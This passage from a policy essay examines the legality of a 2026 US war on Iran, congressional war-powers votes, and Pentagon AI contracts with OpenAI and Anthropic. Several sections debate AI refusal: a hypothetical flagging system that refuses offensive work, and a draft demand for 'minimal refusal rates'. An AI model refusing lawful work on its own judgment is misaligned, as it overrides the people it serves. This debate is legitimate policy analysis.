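The war on Iran was large enough. Its first strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and by the end of March nearly 2,000 people had died across the region. D'Alessandra sorts the administration's changing explanations into three groups.

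| Reason for attacking Iran | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|
| To protect Iranian protesters from their government | Most states and lawyers think that this requires Security Council authorization |
| To change the regime | The Charter protects a state's political independence and makes no exception for bad governments |
| To defend the United States, Israel or other allies | If no armed attack has happened yet, one must at least be imminent |

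The first reason was based on real atrocities. Human rights monitors counted more than 7,000 deaths in the crackdown on protests that peaked in January, and the true number may be as high as 30,000. During the Syrian civil war, Britain argued that a state may intervene in such emergencies without authorization if there is no practicable alternative and the force is limited to relieving the suffering, but few governments agree. D'Alessandra also doubts that protecting people was the main aim, because the killing had peaked a month before the bombing began, and by then Washington was pressing Iran for concessions in nuclear talks.

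Self-defense is the strongest of the three justifications. D'Alessandra accepts that Iran's nuclear program, its missiles and the armed groups it supports are real and persistent threats. But a threat can last for decades without an attack being imminent. A state that uses force has to justify it to the Security Council. She finds that the administration offered few facts to support its claims, some of which were contradictory and some at odds with American intelligence. She reports that most international lawyers reject most of the justifications, and that some call the attack aggression.

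Whether a flagging system should have called the war manifestly illegal is less clear than it was for the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, because most of the evidence about an imminent attack would be secret. But a government that believes an attack is days away can usually say so from the start and stick to that explanation. When its explanation changes from protesters to regime change to missiles, the public record alone is good reason to doubt that anyone tested the case carefully before the bombing. A system that only kept records could have saved each explanation with its date.

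### What Congress did

Congress authorized neither operation beforehand. Late in 2025 both chambers had narrowly rejected resolutions to bar hostilities against Venezuela, and VanLandingham calls that year's attempts to restrain the president there "anemic". She considers the war on Iran unconstitutional, despite the Iranian government's brutality, because Congress played no part in launching it. She traces presidents' habit of acting alone to 1900, when President McKinley sent troops to fight in China without congressional approval. In 2001 Congress authorized war against those behind the September 11 attacks, but in such broad terms that presidents still rely on the authorization 25 years later. Congress also keeps funding operations it never approved.

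This leaves the armed forces as the last barrier to an illegal war. VanLandingham calls them a "firewall made of parchment" because courts and military law give soldiers little room to refuse. The closest thing to resistance she finds is the retirement of Admiral Alvin Holsey in late 2025, which reports linked to his concerns about the boat strikes. She saw no sign of resistance among senior officers in the opening strikes on Iran.

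Once the war had begun, Congress voted often. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* reports 21 votes on war powers between the attack and November 19. The table shows some of them.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber and measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Senate, to withdraw forces unless Congress authorizes the war | Rejected, 47–53 |
| Late June | Senate, on a resolution that the House had already passed | Adopted, 50–48 |
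| July 23 | House, to halt the war unless Congress approves it | Passed, but the Senate blocked a similar measure hours later |
| September 15 | House, on another resolution to end the war | Passed, 220–204 |
| November 19 | Senate, on the resolution the House passed in September | Rejected, 48–51 |

The Council on Foreign Relations described the first Senate vote as almost entirely along party lines. A senator may vote against withdrawal because troops are already under fire, without thinking that the war should have begun. The Senate's refusal to stop the fighting therefore does not necessarily show approval after the fact, though a supporter of the war could call it that. A vote before the attack would have separated the question of starting the war from the question of withdrawing troops.

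The 60-day deadline arrived on May 1. Trump told Congress that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities and stopped the clock. The Miami Herald noted that attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued, and that legal experts doubted the argument would survive in court. If courts accepted it, a president could fight for 59 days, pause, and then start again with a new 60-day limit. The deadline therefore depends on someone other than the president deciding whether the fighting has stopped.

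In June, both chambers directed a president to withdraw forces for the first time since the War Powers Resolution became law in 1973 (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The White House dismissed the vote as having "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). It could dismiss the vote because the measure was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for signature. The 1973 law treats such a resolution as an order to withdraw, but administrations of both parties have called that procedure unconstitutional (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). They have a serious argument, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot make binding law without presenting it to the president.

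The president can veto a joint resolution to end a war, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Constitution seems to require a president to win a majority in both chambers before beginning a war, but a president who begins one alone can usually continue it with the support of just 34 of the 100 senators.

Public opinion did move Congress. Lawfare attributes the shift among Republicans before the June vote to the war's unpopularity, the missed deadline and the recent defeat of several Republican incumbents by Trump-backed challengers. In the midterm elections on November 3, voters named the war among their main concerns and Republicans lost heavily. Yet two weeks later the Senate rejected the latest resolution. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had voted for an earlier one, told CBS he had already made his statement and was using the budget to hold Hegseth accountable.

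Democrats will have 56 senators from January 2027 and, on one projection, 258 of the 435 members of the House. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 members if everyone voted, so Democrats cannot end the war by law without Republican help. They can refuse to fund the war, whose cost Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put at $48.3 billion by November. Refusing funds takes only a majority in one chamber, but it is slow, and members who do it risk being accused of abandoning soldiers in the field.

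American institutions did examine the war. Newspapers reported it, legislators argued about it in public, and voters punished the party that began it. But all this happened after the bombing started, and the votes that succeeded did not bind the president. Legislators also spent more time on who may authorize a war than on whether this one was lawful, and D'Alessandra finds that the debate in Washington paid less attention to international law than to the Constitution. Estlund holds that soldiers must obey only if an open debate precedes the decision to go to war, and no such debate took place.

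### Thompson's case for elected officials

Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, took the government's side on the main principle a few days after the attack on Iran. He argues that laws passed by an elected Congress should determine what the military may do with AI, and that an elected president answers for how the military acts. In his view, Amodei should not set the limits because he answers to nobody outside his company. Thompson shares the worry about surveillance but wants to address it with new laws and stronger oversight.

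He also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, on the difficulty of writing limits into a contract. Suppose a supplier allows its AI to control weapons only for defense. Someone then has to decide whether the AI may protect a ship during an offensive operation, or an aircraft carrier stationed off the coast of a country that regards its presence as a threat. If the supplier interprets the contract, its managers gain a say in military strategy. The same difficulty would arise with a flagging system that refused only offensive work.

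Thompson's other argument builds on Amodei's comparison of selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that dangerous, no government will let a private company control it independently, so Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or the state will destroy it or remove its leader. He does not want the company destroyed. His prediction may be right, but a state's ability to destroy a supplier does not make its wars lawful or its limits on the supplier fair.

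The argument from democracy is much better, and it supports leaving the decision for war to elected officials. But Thompson defines those officials as "a democratically elected President and Congress", and Congress had not authorized the attack on Iran. His principle therefore supports requiring a recorded vote by Congress at least as strongly as it supports "any lawful use" terms. A supplier that required a vote would leave the choice of wars to elected officials, but it would still be choosing which reading of the Constitution to enforce, and the Justice Department disagrees with VanLandingham's.

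Thompson also calls international law "fake" because no institution can enforce it against a strong state. Many lawyers would answer that states still obey it most of the time, and that an American breach gives other governments an excuse to break it too. But if Thompson is right, the word "lawful" in a contract does not rule out a war of aggression, and domestic law is the only restraint.

### Who decides what "lawful" means

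Critics of the new contracts fear that "lawful" will mean whatever the executive branch says it means. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the company's AI "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the AI from controlling autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. The Pentagon writes department policy, so on a plain reading it could loosen that limit by changing the policy.

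OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The published text supports this most clearly for one directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. As further safeguards, the company runs the models on its own cloud service and not on devices that soldiers carry, keeps control of the safety filters, and has engineers with security clearance working alongside the military. It can also end the contract if the government breaks it.

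These safeguards protect OpenAI's own limits, which cover mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published terms do not mention the decision to go to war. An illegal war is presumably not a lawful purpose, so the contract should forbid using the AI in one. But the Office of Legal Counsel would advise the Pentagon that the war was lawful, and American courts have refused to rule on such questions. If OpenAI disagreed and withdrew its service, it might well be designated a supply chain risk, as Anthropic was.

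A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) in March that the contract's ban on "intentional" surveillance was a "get out of jail free card", because officials could later say they had not meant to do it. The word "lawful" is open to a similar criticism, but legislators can change the law and the public can at least read it, which is an advantage over a company's private standard.

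The contracts are harder to interpret. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version that would have required OpenAI to deliver special models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on February 6 to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon removed it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

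The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, and said days later that the document was not the final text. In the February 27 contract for classified networks, the passage under the same heading and a section called "System Oversight" are entirely blacked out.

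This is good evidence that someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, since OpenAI itself attributes the draft to the Pentagon, but it is not evidence that OpenAI supplied one. A low refusal rate can also be reasonable. An ordinary chatbot refuses to rank targets for a drone strike, and an army defending its country lawfully needs help with that. The important question is whether the model would still refuse an order to bomb a hospital, and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not distinguish that refusal from a refusal to rank targets.

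Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. But she also objects to private companies deciding which limits apply to a state's use of force, because she thinks that is the state's obligation. She agrees with Thompson that suppliers should not judge wars, though she trusts the Pentagon far less than he does. Her concern suggests a need for independent assessment and published terms, because a legislature can hardly supervise how its armed forces use a system if it cannot find out what they bought.

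### Parliaments that vote first

Some countries ask their legislature before sending troops abroad. In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve armed deployments abroad in advance. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then ask for approval without delay and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses. A 2005 statute requires the request to state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the cost, the duration and the legal basis. Most mandates last about a year, and to extend one the government must defend it before the Bundestag again.

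German judges, unlike American ones, are also willing to rule on such decisions. In 2008 the same court decided that the government should have asked for the Bundestag's approval before German crews flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Germany's system has weaknesses too. A chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag, which approves nearly every request to deploy troops. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder tied a vote on sending troops against terrorism to his own survival in office and won with two votes more than he needed, so some members were voting on the government as much as on the deployment. The Bundestag also approved taking part in NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, which the Security Council had not authorized. In 2003 the government let American forces use bases in Germany without a Bundestag vote.

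Legislators sometimes refuse to support military action. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285–272 against military action in Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result although no statute obliged him to. Members remembered the mistaken intelligence about Iraq ten years earlier and were not satisfied with the new evidence. Such a vote lets legislators examine the cause before the proposed action has killed anyone. Opponents in Britain did not need a veto-proof majority to prevent the action because the government had asked first.

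Software that required a recorded vote would be easy to use in Germany, where the vote is recorded before a planned deployment begins. The United States could not have used it to help attack Iran on February 28, unless it was designed to follow the Justice Department's view that no vote was necessary. Under the appeals court's ruling, a supplier that added this requirement on its own would risk exclusion. Congress could impose it by law, but if it had the votes to override a veto, it could probably also have stopped the war. Congress would have a better chance if it added the requirement to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, before the next war begins.
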